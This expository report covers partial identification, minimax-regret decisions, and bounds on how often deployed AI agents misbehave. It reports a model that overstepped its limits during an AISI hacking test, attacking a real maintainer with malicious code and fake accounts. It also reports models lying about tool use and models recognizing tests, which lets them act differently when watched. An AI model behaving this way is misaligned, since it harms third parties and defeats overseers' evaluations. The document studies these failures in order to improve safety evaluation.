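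The minimax-regret criterion counts missed gains as well as losses. Regret is the difference between the result the developers got and the best result they could have had if they had known the true effect. Under this criterion, they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the same example, the maximum regret is 17 points for dropping the rule and 1.3 points for keeping it, so the developers keep it.

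The last criterion averages the gain over a prior, a probability distribution that expresses the developers' beliefs. Suppose they believe the effect is either −0.114, because the transport assumption holds, or −0.024, because nobody answers questions on long tasks. With a cost of 0.05, the rule has a positive average gain unless they think the second case is more than 71% likely.

### What share of tasks should get the rule

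Manski shows that if the developers can split the tasks, giving the rule to only some of them usually minimizes the maximum regret.

Let δ be the share of tasks that get the rule. If the gain is positive, every task should have had it, and the regret is the gain lost on the remaining tasks, at most (1 − δ)U. If the gain is negative, no task should have had it, and the regret is at most δ|L|. The first maximum falls as δ rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

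(1 − δ)U = δ|L|

δ = U / (U + |L|)

At a Λ of 1.5, the share is 0.259 / (0.259 + 0.012), or about 95%. If the rule's drawbacks are equivalent to 0.05 deletions per task, the share falls to 0.209 / (0.209 + 0.062), or about 77%.

Splitting the tasks reduces maximum regret only slightly when the share given the rule is close to 100%. Without the cost, giving every task the rule has a maximum regret of 0.0123, and the 95% split reduces it to 0.0118. With the cost, the 77% split reduces it from 0.062 to 0.048.

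A split has a more practical advantage if the developers assign the rule at random, because deployment then becomes a trial in the target population. If every task got the rule, the developers would have no comparison group. Applying the rule to 95% of 10,000 deployment tasks would leave 500 without it, which is enough to estimate the effect to within about 0.037 and to tell −0.114 from −0.024.

A split may be impossible because all customers share one set of instructions or a law requires equal treatment. The criterion is then to apply the rule to everyone if U is larger than |L|, and to no one if U is smaller. The developers would keep the rule with or without the cost.

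A split is still possible under interference, but the formula may be wrong, because Manski assumes that treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. If widespread use of the rule creates a queue of unanswered questions, the gain per task depends on how many tasks have the rule. The two straight lines in the derivation then become curves, which may meet at a different share.

The formula also treats L and U as exact. Using the ends of the 95% interval instead would reduce the share from 95% to 85%, but the derivation doesn't support this because a confidence limit isn't the worst possible value. To include sampling error properly, Manski follows the statistician Abraham Wald and judges a decision rule by its average result over repeated samples. The regret in a given state of the world is then the probability of choosing wrongly times the loss from that choice.

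Conventional hypothesis tests account only for the probability of an error. At a Λ of 1.5, the 95% interval includes zero, so developers who treat "no rule" as the default and require a significant result would leave the rule out, even though the possible gain is many times larger than the possible loss. Manski also objects to the customary error rates. Tests usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a useful one, and the theory gives no reason to think patients would want this trade.

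### Incredible certitude

Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. Wishful extrapolation is one form of it, and others could easily arise with the coding agent. If the developers announced an effect of −0.114 and a critic announced −0.024, both without an interval, these would be what Manski calls dueling certitudes. If the developers chose a Λ of 1.3 because it let them keep the rule, they would be conflating science and advocacy.

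Manski argues that incentives lead researchers to adopt assumptions they can't persuasively defend. Journals and colleagues reward strong, novel findings, and the public rewards simple analyses that lead to clear recommendations.

Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, so the transport assumption needs a better defense than being the simplest explanation consistent with the data. For the coding agent, "deployment works just like the trial" is simpler than "people are often away from their desks", but the trial's results fit both.

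The developers could also get a precise number by changing the question. They could report the trial's own effect of −0.078, which randomization supports, and leave readers to apply it to deployment themselves. Manski criticizes economists who similarly estimate effects for whatever subgroup their data happen to identify, because they gain certainty about an effect that no policymaker asked about.

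The usual objection to reporting an interval is that decision makers need one number. In climate research, for example, several dozen groups run their own models, and nobody has found an accepted way to rank them. Yet, according to Manski, virtually all methods for combining the models produce a single projection, partly because modelers think policymakers require one.

Modelers also point out that the average projection is more accurate than the typical model. Manski replies that this can follow from algebra alone. The squared error of the average of several forecasts can't exceed the average of their squared errors, even if all the forecasts are bad.

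Averaging can also hide what a decision depends on. The midpoint between −0.114 and −0.024 is −0.069, which would justify a rule whose harms amount to 0.05. But if −0.024 is correct, the rule does more harm than good.

The better reply to the objection is that the developers need one action, not one estimate, and they can get an action from a range by applying any of the three criteria. Somebody still has to choose the criterion, and Manski accepts that none of them can make a decision optimal, only reasonable. A manager who wanted a single number might fairly complain that the analyst has replaced one hard question with another. But the manager can see the new question and answer it, whereas reporting a point estimate would have settled it without anyone noticing.

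### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian would put a prior on the unknown quantity and report the average effect. This gives a single number without requiring the transport assumption to hold. The calculation is easy when the problem comes from a linear modifier. With a β of 0.20 for time pressure, the average effect depends only on the average of the developers' beliefs about the share of tasks with deadlines. If that average is 40%, the average effect is −0.054, so the benefit barely exceeds the 0.05 needed to justify the rule, and above 42% it falls short.

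Manski replies that people often have no credible basis for a prior. Suppose one developer expects deadlines on 30% of tasks and another expects 50%. The first would put the average effect at −0.074 and the second at −0.034, and they would still disagree after a trial of a million tasks.

Readers also cannot treat a Bayesian interval as a confidence interval for the identified set. *Monte Carlo Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (2016) tested intervals built from simple percentiles of simulated draws of the kind Bayesian methods use. In one design close to point identification, the 90% intervals contained the whole identified set only about 66% of the time.

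Bayesians can answer that minimax regret also requires a judgment, because somebody has to choose the range. Without a cost, the share of tasks that should get the rule under minimax regret is 100% at a Λ of 1.2, 95% at 1.5, 79% at 2 and 50% under worst-case bounds. If the developers know only that 22% of tasks end in a deletion without the rule, the share falls to 22%. The criterion also uses only the two ends of the range, which are often the least believable values. At a Λ of 1.5, for example, both ends require the deletion rates with and without the rule to move in opposite directions.

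A prior makes more sense when the developers can name the modifier, because they can then check their beliefs about it. They could look for deadlines in a sample of deployment tasks and replace most of the prior with data. If they have no idea what might differ in deployment, a prior would be mostly guesswork, and using a range with minimax regret requires fewer assumptions.

Neither approach protects them from a possibility they have left out. Manski points out that decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and gives no guidance on states left off the list. If the range stops at −0.054 and the true effect is −0.024, all three criteria will use the wrong numbers.

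## Bounds on how often an AI agent will misbehave in deployment

Developers test an AI agent on tasks they choose, then release it to users who set their own tasks. In this report's terms, the tests are the trial, deployment is the target, and the treatment is whatever the developers change, such as the model version, the instructions or a safeguard.

Some of the developers' questions are about effects, such as whether the coding agent's rule will still prevent deletions. But the decision to release an agent usually also depends on a rate, namely how often the agent will do something harmful in the one configuration that users get.

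### Why a rate is harder to carry over than an effect

Errors that are the same in both arms of a trial cancel out of the effect, but they remain in the rate for a single arm. If messier folders add three percentage points to the deletion rate with or without the rule, the effect stays the same, but the rate with the rule rises from 10.6% to 13.6%. If messier folders instead double both rates, the developers were right to keep the rule, but 21.2% of tasks end in an unrequested deletion, twice as many as they expected.

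Tests can therefore be a good guide to which of two versions is safer even when they poorly estimate how safe either one is. But the comparison also fails if the change between versions affects how the agent responds to tests. For example, a new model may recognize tests more often than the old one did, so the testing conditions distort the two versions' results differently.

### Belief in being tested

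In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, an exercise in hacking a simulated network and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

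Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked them because it believed they were simulated, such attacks might be rare in deployment, where models have less reason to believe this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reports experiments that tested this explanation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

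On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer and the internet connection were real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated its tools' responses. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

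With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

In these replays, information about whether the target was real had a moderation strength of about zero, so evaluators can't dismiss the attack by arguing that the model thought nobody would get hurt. But the replays started from a run that was about to go wrong, and the attack rate was already 100%. They don't show how often a model with better information would have reached that point. They also varied what the model had read, which isn't quite the same as what it believed.

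Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model's beliefs about a test can bias the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more often than it would in deployment, while a model that thinks evaluators are checking its conduct rather than its hacking skills may attack less often.

The second problem makes it hard to compare model versions. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But the possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it came up much more often in the reasoning of newer Anthropic models, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

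Suppose a new model attacks in 0.3% of test runs, recognizes the test in 90% of them, and never attacks when it does. It then attacks in 3% of the remaining runs. If those runs are typical of how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested, its attack rate in similar deployment tasks is 3%, ten times the test result. Without that assumption, the runs in which it recognized the test are like uncovered units, and the deployment rate could be anything from 0.3% to 90.3%.

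### Tools, users and task length

Tests also differ from deployment in using unrealistic tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of the simulated exercises, but in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently with real tools.

Tools also determine what an agent can do. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver malicious code. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical barriers in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Their rates could therefore differ widely in a deployment with fewer barriers, such as one where the agent already has an email account. But Opus 5.5 also showed more awareness of being tested, so we can't safely assume that its rate would stay at 0% in deployment either.

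User behavior is harder to reproduce, because real users correct the agent, change their minds and adapt to what it does. Task length can matter in less obvious ways than in the invented example. As its task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A short test might miss such a change.

Evaluators can reduce the imbalance in these modifiers by making tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test setup whose transcripts models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment data. They list the coverage of their scenarios as a limitation, and realism can't fix that, because a realistic test still covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

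### Simulating the next deployment

OpenAI has tried to get around this by taking its test prompts from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
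3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for every known kind, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Simulated deployments bring the covariate mix close to the target's without reweighting, and they are harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labeled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated deployments, the share labeled as tests and two other measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

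Williams and colleagues tracked 20 behaviors, from hate speech to lying about tool results, across about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared the forecast rate of each behavior with its actual rate in three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), for a total of 60 comparisons. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates.

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91. But some behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a forecast that only roughly preserved their order would have a high correlation.

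Simulation was better at predicting the direction of change. Among behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 84% of the time. On the 13 such changes where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, simulation was right 12 times and the usual tests were right 7 times. The usual tests use prompts chosen because they had led to misbehavior before.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they did so after the release because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. They also registered a comparison with the simplest forecast, that each behavior's rate would not change from the previous deployment.

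Simulation was closer than that forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but developers can use that advantage only if they know beforehand which rates will change.

The table shows the five largest misses for GPT-5.4 and one clear success, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

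| Behavior | Forecast | Previous deployment's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Its actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas the previous rate was too low by a factor of only about 3. Sampling error can't explain the forecast's miss, because the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would be about three replies in a simulation of 200,000, and a 95% interval around three replies reaches only about 4 per 100,000.

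### Environment error and prompt shift

After the release, the researchers could look for the cause. They ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on prompts from its own deployment. The ratio of the actual rate to the original forecast then splits into two parts:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / forecast)

The environment error is the ratio of the actual rate to the rerun rate. Both rates come from the same model and the same source of prompts, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the simulated surroundings, such as the tools. This error is a failure of the transport assumption. The prompt shift is the ratio of the rerun rate to the forecast. It arises because users ask for different things after the release, which makes it an error in the covariate mix.

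Few studies can separate these sources of error, and here the largest misses came mainly from the environment. Without environment error, the worst miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. Environment error therefore accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking miss, and a better sample of prompts would not have removed it. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that processed simulated conversations differently from real ones, and they have since fixed it.

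Tools are a more lasting problem, because an agent that edits files or sends network requests depends on the state of other systems, and developers can't run an unreleased model on live ones. The researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

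### Turning past errors into a range

Developers can use a record of past forecast errors to put a range around a single forecast. Suppose they forecast 10 incidents per 100,000 replies. If they allow for an error of a factor of 5 in either direction, the actual rate lies between 2 and 50. If they allow for the factor of 21 from calculator hacking, it could be as high as 210. For a rare behavior, allowing for a factor of 5 is much like setting Λ to 5, except that recorded errors also include the effect of the prompt shift.

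The choice of factor matters if the developers have a limit in mind. If they would delay the release at 100 per 100,000, the tipping point is a factor of 10. They would then delay the release if they assumed the worst error, but not if they assumed the typical one.

The published errors for GPT-5.4 help with this choice. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of 2, four were off by a factor of 2 to 4, and one was off by a factor of 21. All five of the larger errors were underestimates. A symmetric range may therefore be misleading, because when the forecast was 10, the actual value was much more likely to be 30 than 3.

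The sixty pairs also contain less information than sixty independent pairs would, because behaviors in the same release share the same software and one fault can spoil many forecasts at once. If the next release is like another draw from the same pool as the first three, there is a 1 in 4 chance that its worst error will exceed all of theirs.

Developers can measure part of the environment error before a release by also simulating the old model, whose behavior in deployment they already know. The simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, about 3% lower than for GPT-5.2. Applying that decrease to GPT-5.2's actual rate gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to its actual rate of 63.4.

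This correction carries over an effect as a ratio and takes the starting rate from deployment. It works if the environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which isn't guaranteed. For sexual content, the same correction lowers the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the actual rate of 110.

### Why worst-case bounds fail for rare events

Worst-case bounds are almost useless for rare events when the tests leave part of the target population uncovered. Suppose the tests cover 99% of deployment traffic, and the agent misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies there. If every reply in the remaining 1% could be bad, that adds up to 1,000 incidents per 100,000 replies. The overall rate could then be anywhere from about 10 to 1,010 per 100,000, and the upper bound would hardly change if the agent behaved perfectly in the tests. To kethe upper bound below 20, the tests would have to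 cover at least 99.99% of traffic.

In practice, the gaps are probably much larger than 1%. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, users who had opted out of data sharing, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through OpenAI's API.

A limit on the ratio is more useful here. If the developers assume that the agent misbehaves at most 21 times as often in the uncovered 1% of traffic as in the rest, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 12 per 100,000. They need to justify the 21, though, and the traffic may have gone uncovered because it is unusual.

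As with Λ, a limit on the ratio doesn't work for behavior that never occurred in the tests, but the developers can start from a confidence limit instead. If none of n independent replies is bad, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so after a simulation of a million conversations with no bad replies, the rate could still be as high as 3 per million. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in that simulation. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterward, but they add that this would fail if a new capability created risks that old conversations don't reveal.

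Severe failures are the hardest to anticipate this way. In its review of four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment this severe.

### Errors in automated judges

All these rates depend on a grader, a model that labels the agent's behavior. When Williams and colleagues report an error of a factor of 2, the grader flagged either twice or half as many replies after release as in the simulation. If the grader missed half of all bad replies both in simulation and after release, the forecast could match the flagged rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

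Evaluators often correct for a judge's mistakes by measuring them once on examples that people have labeled. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. The corrected rate is

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that this correction can itself fail to carry over to a new population, because judges' accuracy can depend on the kind of transcript they read. In an earlier analysis that the paper cites, three judges labeled whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges' sensitivity was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of transcripts, but between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third.

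Suppose an agent succeeds on half its tasks and the judge has a specificity of 0.9. If the judge's sensitivity was 0.88 on the labeled examples but is only 0.6 on this agent's longer transcripts, it marks 35% of tasks as successes. Correcting with the 0.88 figure lowers the estimate to 32%, further from the true 50%. The same drop in sensitivity could make a new model look safer if it takes more steps, because the judge would catch less of the misbehavior in its longer transcripts.

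When some kinds of transcript have no usable labeled examples, Ameur and colleagues recommend an interval. In their constructed example, 20% of an agent's runs are of this kind, and the remaining runs contribute 0.445 to its success rate. Counting the uncertain runs first as failures and then as successes gives an interval from 0.445 to 0.645, which contains the true rate of 0.525. Naive extrapolation from short transcripts gives 0.431, which is too low to be possible even if every uncertain run failed.

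For rare misbehavior, an uncertain 20% would make the interval far too wide. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give bounds that need only minimum values for the judge's accuracy. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, then

(share flagged + b − 1) / b ≤ true rate ≤ (share flagged) / a

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the judge flags 10 replies per 100,000. If it catches at least half of all bad replies, the true rate is at most 20. If it catches only 18%, as the weakest judge did on long transcripts, the upper limit is about 55.

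The lower limit is zero unless the judge's specificity is above 99.99%, because a judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 would produce all 10 flags even if the agent never misbehaved.

Chen and colleagues prove that, without outside information about the judges' accuracy, their answers are compatible with any true rate of misbehavior from 0 to 1, however many judges there are. Models share training data and can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them may be weak evidence that they are right.

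Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend having people check a random sample of the runs, chosen with known probabilities. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the usual correction was off by up to 0.245 and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts. With random human checks, the largest bias was below 0.003.

That comparison concerned success rates, which are easy to estimate from a modest sample. Rare events take much more human checking. People can review every flagged reply, but they also have to look for bad replies that the judge missed. To show that fewer than 10 in 100,000 unflagged replies are bad, they would have to read about 30,000 unflagged replies and find no bad ones.

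Developers who monitor a deployment also tend to check the results repeatedly and stop when the answer looks clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with up to 3,000 runs. When they recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, it contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of simulations. An interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

### Bounds for a version nobody has tried

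Developers update models faster than anyone can run trials. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) ask what we can learn about a new version of a model from a randomized trial of an earlier one. They consider predictive models that advise people such as radiologists, not agents that act on their own.

The researchers can run the new version on the old trial's patient records to see where it agrees with the tested models and where it is right. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that doctors rely more on better-performing models, and that this reliance helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong.

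In their example, three tested models have precisions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for one kind of patient, and the new version has 0.7. For one patient with pneumonia, the new version and the two better models diagnose it correctly, while the weakest model suggests bronchitis. Under the assumptions, the patient does at least as well with the new version as with the weakest model, which was wrong, and no better than with the 0.8 model, which gives the same advice and gets more trust. Where no tested model provides a limit, the researchers use the lowest or highest possible outcome.

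The trial can contradict these assumptions but can't confirm them. For instance, if patients did better with a wrong model than with a right one, the assumption about correct predictions would be false.

Applying this to agents would take stronger assumptions, because an agent's actions change what happens next. Two versions may start with the same command and do different things ten steps later. Suppose a new version of the coding agent proposes the same plan as the old one on 90% of deployment tasks, and the developers assume that the same plan leads to the same result. If the old version's deletion rate on those tasks was 10.6%, the new version's rate across all tasks is between 9.5% and 19.5%. The developers can't say more about the other 10% of tasks without a theory of what the agent is trying to maximize. This range might be narrow enough to be useful for deletions, but for a behavior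 that occurs in 10 of 100,000 tasks, disagreement on 10% of tasks would leave the rate almost completely unknown.

### Claims that don't need a deployment distribution

Sometimes nobody can defend a guess about what deployment will look like, for example because the product is new or the worry is about a few hostile users. An average over test scenarios then doesn't predict how often the agent will misbehave. The 60% attack rate for Mythos 5, for instance, is an average over 100 scenarios that an automated system wrote, and no company's work consists of that mix.

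The developers can bound both the coding agent's overall rate of deleting files and the rule's effect on it without knowing the mix of short and long tasks, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values it averages. With the rule, the agent deletes files on 4% of short tasks and 15% of long ones, so its overall rate is between 4% and 15%. The rule's effect is between −0.15 and −0.06, so it lowers the rate for any mix. The developers still need the transport assumption for tasks of the same length.

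If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's scenarios and Mythos 5 behaved as it did in them, it would try to deliver malicious code in 6 of every 100,000 tasks. A customer who knows how often such tasks come up can replace the one in 10,000 with that figure.

A single run can establish the narrowest claim, that a particular version of an agent misbehaved in a particular scenario. This may be enough to justify a safeguard such as cutting off internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The absence of bad behavior supports much less. If a model behaved well in 100 independently drawn scenarios, it could still misbehave in up to 3% of scenarios of the same kind, and the results would not limit how often it misbehaves in other kinds.

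### Established practice and proposals

Scenario tests, automated judges and prompts chosen because they caused problems before are all established practice. OpenAI publishes results on such prompts in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These prompts are useful for finding failures, but they gave the correct direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, which suggests that they are a poor basis for predicting how rates will change.

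Deployment simulation is at an earlier stage. Published results cover three releases by one company, and only one set of forecasts was made without knowledge of the outcomes. Outsiders can try a weaker version with public conversations. Williams and colleagues got an average error of a factor of 2.44 using WildChat, an old public collection, compared with 1.75 using recent private data.

Random human checks use estimators that statisticians have known for decades, but using them to rank agents is a recent proposal. Zhang and colleagues have tested their proposed bounds in a partly synthetic simulation, but not on a deployed agent. Ranges based on past forecast errors would be the easiest of these methods to adopt, since a developer would only need to keep its old forecasts and publish their errors.

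## What an agent's past choices reveal about its choices in a new setting

Developers can forecast an agent's misbehavior from its past error rates without knowing why it acts as it does. But if a new setting differs from every earlier one, they may have to reason from the agent's goals and beliefs, as people do with each other. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out the limits of such predictions when the agent's behavior is the only evidence.

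### An agent that acts on a model

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has an internal causal model, which specifies how each variable in its surroundings depends on the others. The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't. The model also implies what would happen if something forced a variable to a new value, and the agent's choices in a new setting depend on these implications. Bellot and colleagues call anything the model implies a belief, without claiming that the agent works like a human mind.

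An assumption called grounding requires the model to predict, for every available decision, the same outcome probabilities that observers see in the past setting. Long training by trial and error might produce such a model. Observers know how each decision turned out, but they can't inspect the model.

The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated with the agent's model of the new setting. Many models fit the same data, so the gap has a range of possible values. If every possible value is positive, the agent will not choose the second decision. An agent is weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough to guarantee safety if observers can rule out the unsafe decision.

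The unknown here is what the agent believes, whereas in earlier sections it was how the world would respond to a treatment. The bounds apply to an agent's choice even if its model is wrong and the choice turns out badly.

### When observers can rule out a decision

Suppose the coding agent chooses for itself whether to ask before deleting files or delete them at once, and its utility is 1 if the task succeeds. Someone was available to answer questions on a share p of past tasks, and someone will be available on every task in the new setting.

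For the share p, nothing changes, so the agent expects the success rates that observers have already seen. On the other tasks, nobody has seen what happens when a person is available, and the agent's model could put either decision's success rate anywhere from 0 to 1. If asking succeeded more often than deleting by a margin g when someone was available, the smallest possible preference gap in favor of asking is

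p·g − (1 − p)

This is the lower worst-case bound for a trial that covers a share p of its target, with g in place of the trial's effect. It is above zero, and observers can rule out deleting at once, if

p > 1 / (1 + g)

If asking succeeded on 90% of such tasks and deleting on 40%, g is 0.5, and p has to exceed two-thirds for the smallest gap to be above zero. At a p of 0.8, the smallest gap is 0.2, so the agent will ask. At a p of 0.6, it is −0.1, so the agent could either ask or delete.

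Because g can't exceed 1, observers can never rule out a decision if the new condition held in half of past cases or fewer. Only 10% of the coding agent's trial tasks had tight deadlines, so without further assumptions, observers couldn't tell what the agent would choose if every task had one, even with unlimited data of that kind.

Prediction becomes harder if the agent learns something else before it decides, such as whether the task is long. The theorem allows the change in setting to affect this information too. Suppose someone was available on 80% of past tasks, and half of the tasks with someone available were long. In the new setting, up to a third of long tasks could be ones where nobody would have been available before. For long tasks, the known share could therefore fall from 80% to 67%, and an advantage of 50 points would no longer be quite enough to predict the agent's choice.

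### Two models of the same patients

In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its developers consider using it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings their blood pressure to a particular level. In the past, 40% of patients had that level without the drug. The table shows the share of patients who do well.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
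|---|---|---|
| All past patients | 40% | 60% |
| Past patients with that blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the past data exactly, but they differ on the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug would change. In the first model, treatment A fails for all of these patients and B works for two-thirds of them. In the second, A works for all of them and B for none. An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A.

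With p = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the smallest gap in favor of B is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is the gap in the second model. The smallest gap in favor of A is 0.4 × (−0.5) − 0.6 = −0.8. Both are negative, so observers can't rule out either treatment. Treatment B has the same 50-point advantage that asking had in the coding example, but too few past patients had the relevant blood pressure to rule out A.

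### Changes that nobody has specified

An agent may know that a variable will behave differently in the new setting without knowing how. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in this case, no past data can help observers rule out any value of the preference gap from −1 to 1.

If the condition is yes-or-no, for example, the agent might expect the change to reverse it for every patient, so that those who had the blood pressure level lose it and the others gain it. Nobody has seen any of these patients in their new state, so a model that fits the data can assign them any outcomes.

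Covariate data from the new setting can help. If the AI knows that 90% of patients in a new population have the blood pressure level, the theorem gives a smallest gap for those patients of about −0.56 in favor of B and −1 in favor of A. Bellot and colleagues note that this bound isn't always sharp, and a direct calculation gives −0.89 for the second figure. The formula in the main text has a sign error, which the appendix corrects. If the AI knew that only 60% had the level, this wouldn't help, since they could all be patients who wouldn't have had it before.

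An agent's past choices in several settings are useful when the new setting combines changes. Suppose someone will always be available to answer the coding agent's questions and every task will have a tight deadline. If both were true of only 8% of ordinary tasks, p is 0.08. But suppose the agent also worked for a customer who set tight deadlines on every task and had someone available for 80% of them. For that customer's tasks, p is 0.8. If asking was again 50 points better than deleting at once, that is enough to rule out deleting at once in the new setting. Observers can use the best bound from any setting, provided that the agent's model matches the data in all of them.

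### Imperfect agents

Bellot and colleagues relax each of their main assumptions, starting with the assumption that the agent's beliefs match the data exactly. If the agent's probability for any event can be off by up to 10 percentage points, they estimate by random sampling that the smallest gaps in the medical example are −0.55 and −0.88. Random sampling can miss the worst case, and the exact minimums are −0.6 and −0.9. In the coding example with a p of 0.8, the same allowance lowers the smallest gap from 0.2 to zero, so observers could no longer rule out deleting at once.

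Another version describes an agent that only roughly maximizes utility and may ignore small differences. The smallest gap then has to exceed a threshold instead of zero. The threshold is hard to choose, because the agent's past choices reveal it only if some of them were between options with nearly equal utility.

The agent may also have learned a proxy goal, which is similar but not identical to the utility that observers measure. Bellot and colleagues assume that the proxy counts at least 90% of true successes as successes, which gives smallest gaps of −0.64 and −0.82. Under this assumption the smallest gap can never be above zero, even if the proxy counts every true success, though they describe such bounds as possibly informative. The gap can't be above zero because the proxy could also count every failure as a success, so the agent might see no difference between a good decision and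 a bad one.

Observers also need a limit on how often the proxy counts failures as successes. If that limit is 10%, the 50-point advantage of asking is still at least 35 points when measured by the proxy. With a p of 0.8, the smallest gap is 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.08, which is enough to predict that the agent will ask.

Assumptions about causes can narrow the range. If observers know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery among otherwise similar patients, past patients with the right blood pressure are a good guide to how patients will recover when a drug gives them that blood pressure. But the agent has to believe this too, because its own model determines its choice.

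### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some beliefs are even harder to infer because they concern what would have happened to the same person under other circumstances. For example, an agent might consider its decisions fair if it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the differences in outcome the agent might believe in always span an interval of width 1 that includes zero. Observers can therefore never conclude from behavior that the agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair.

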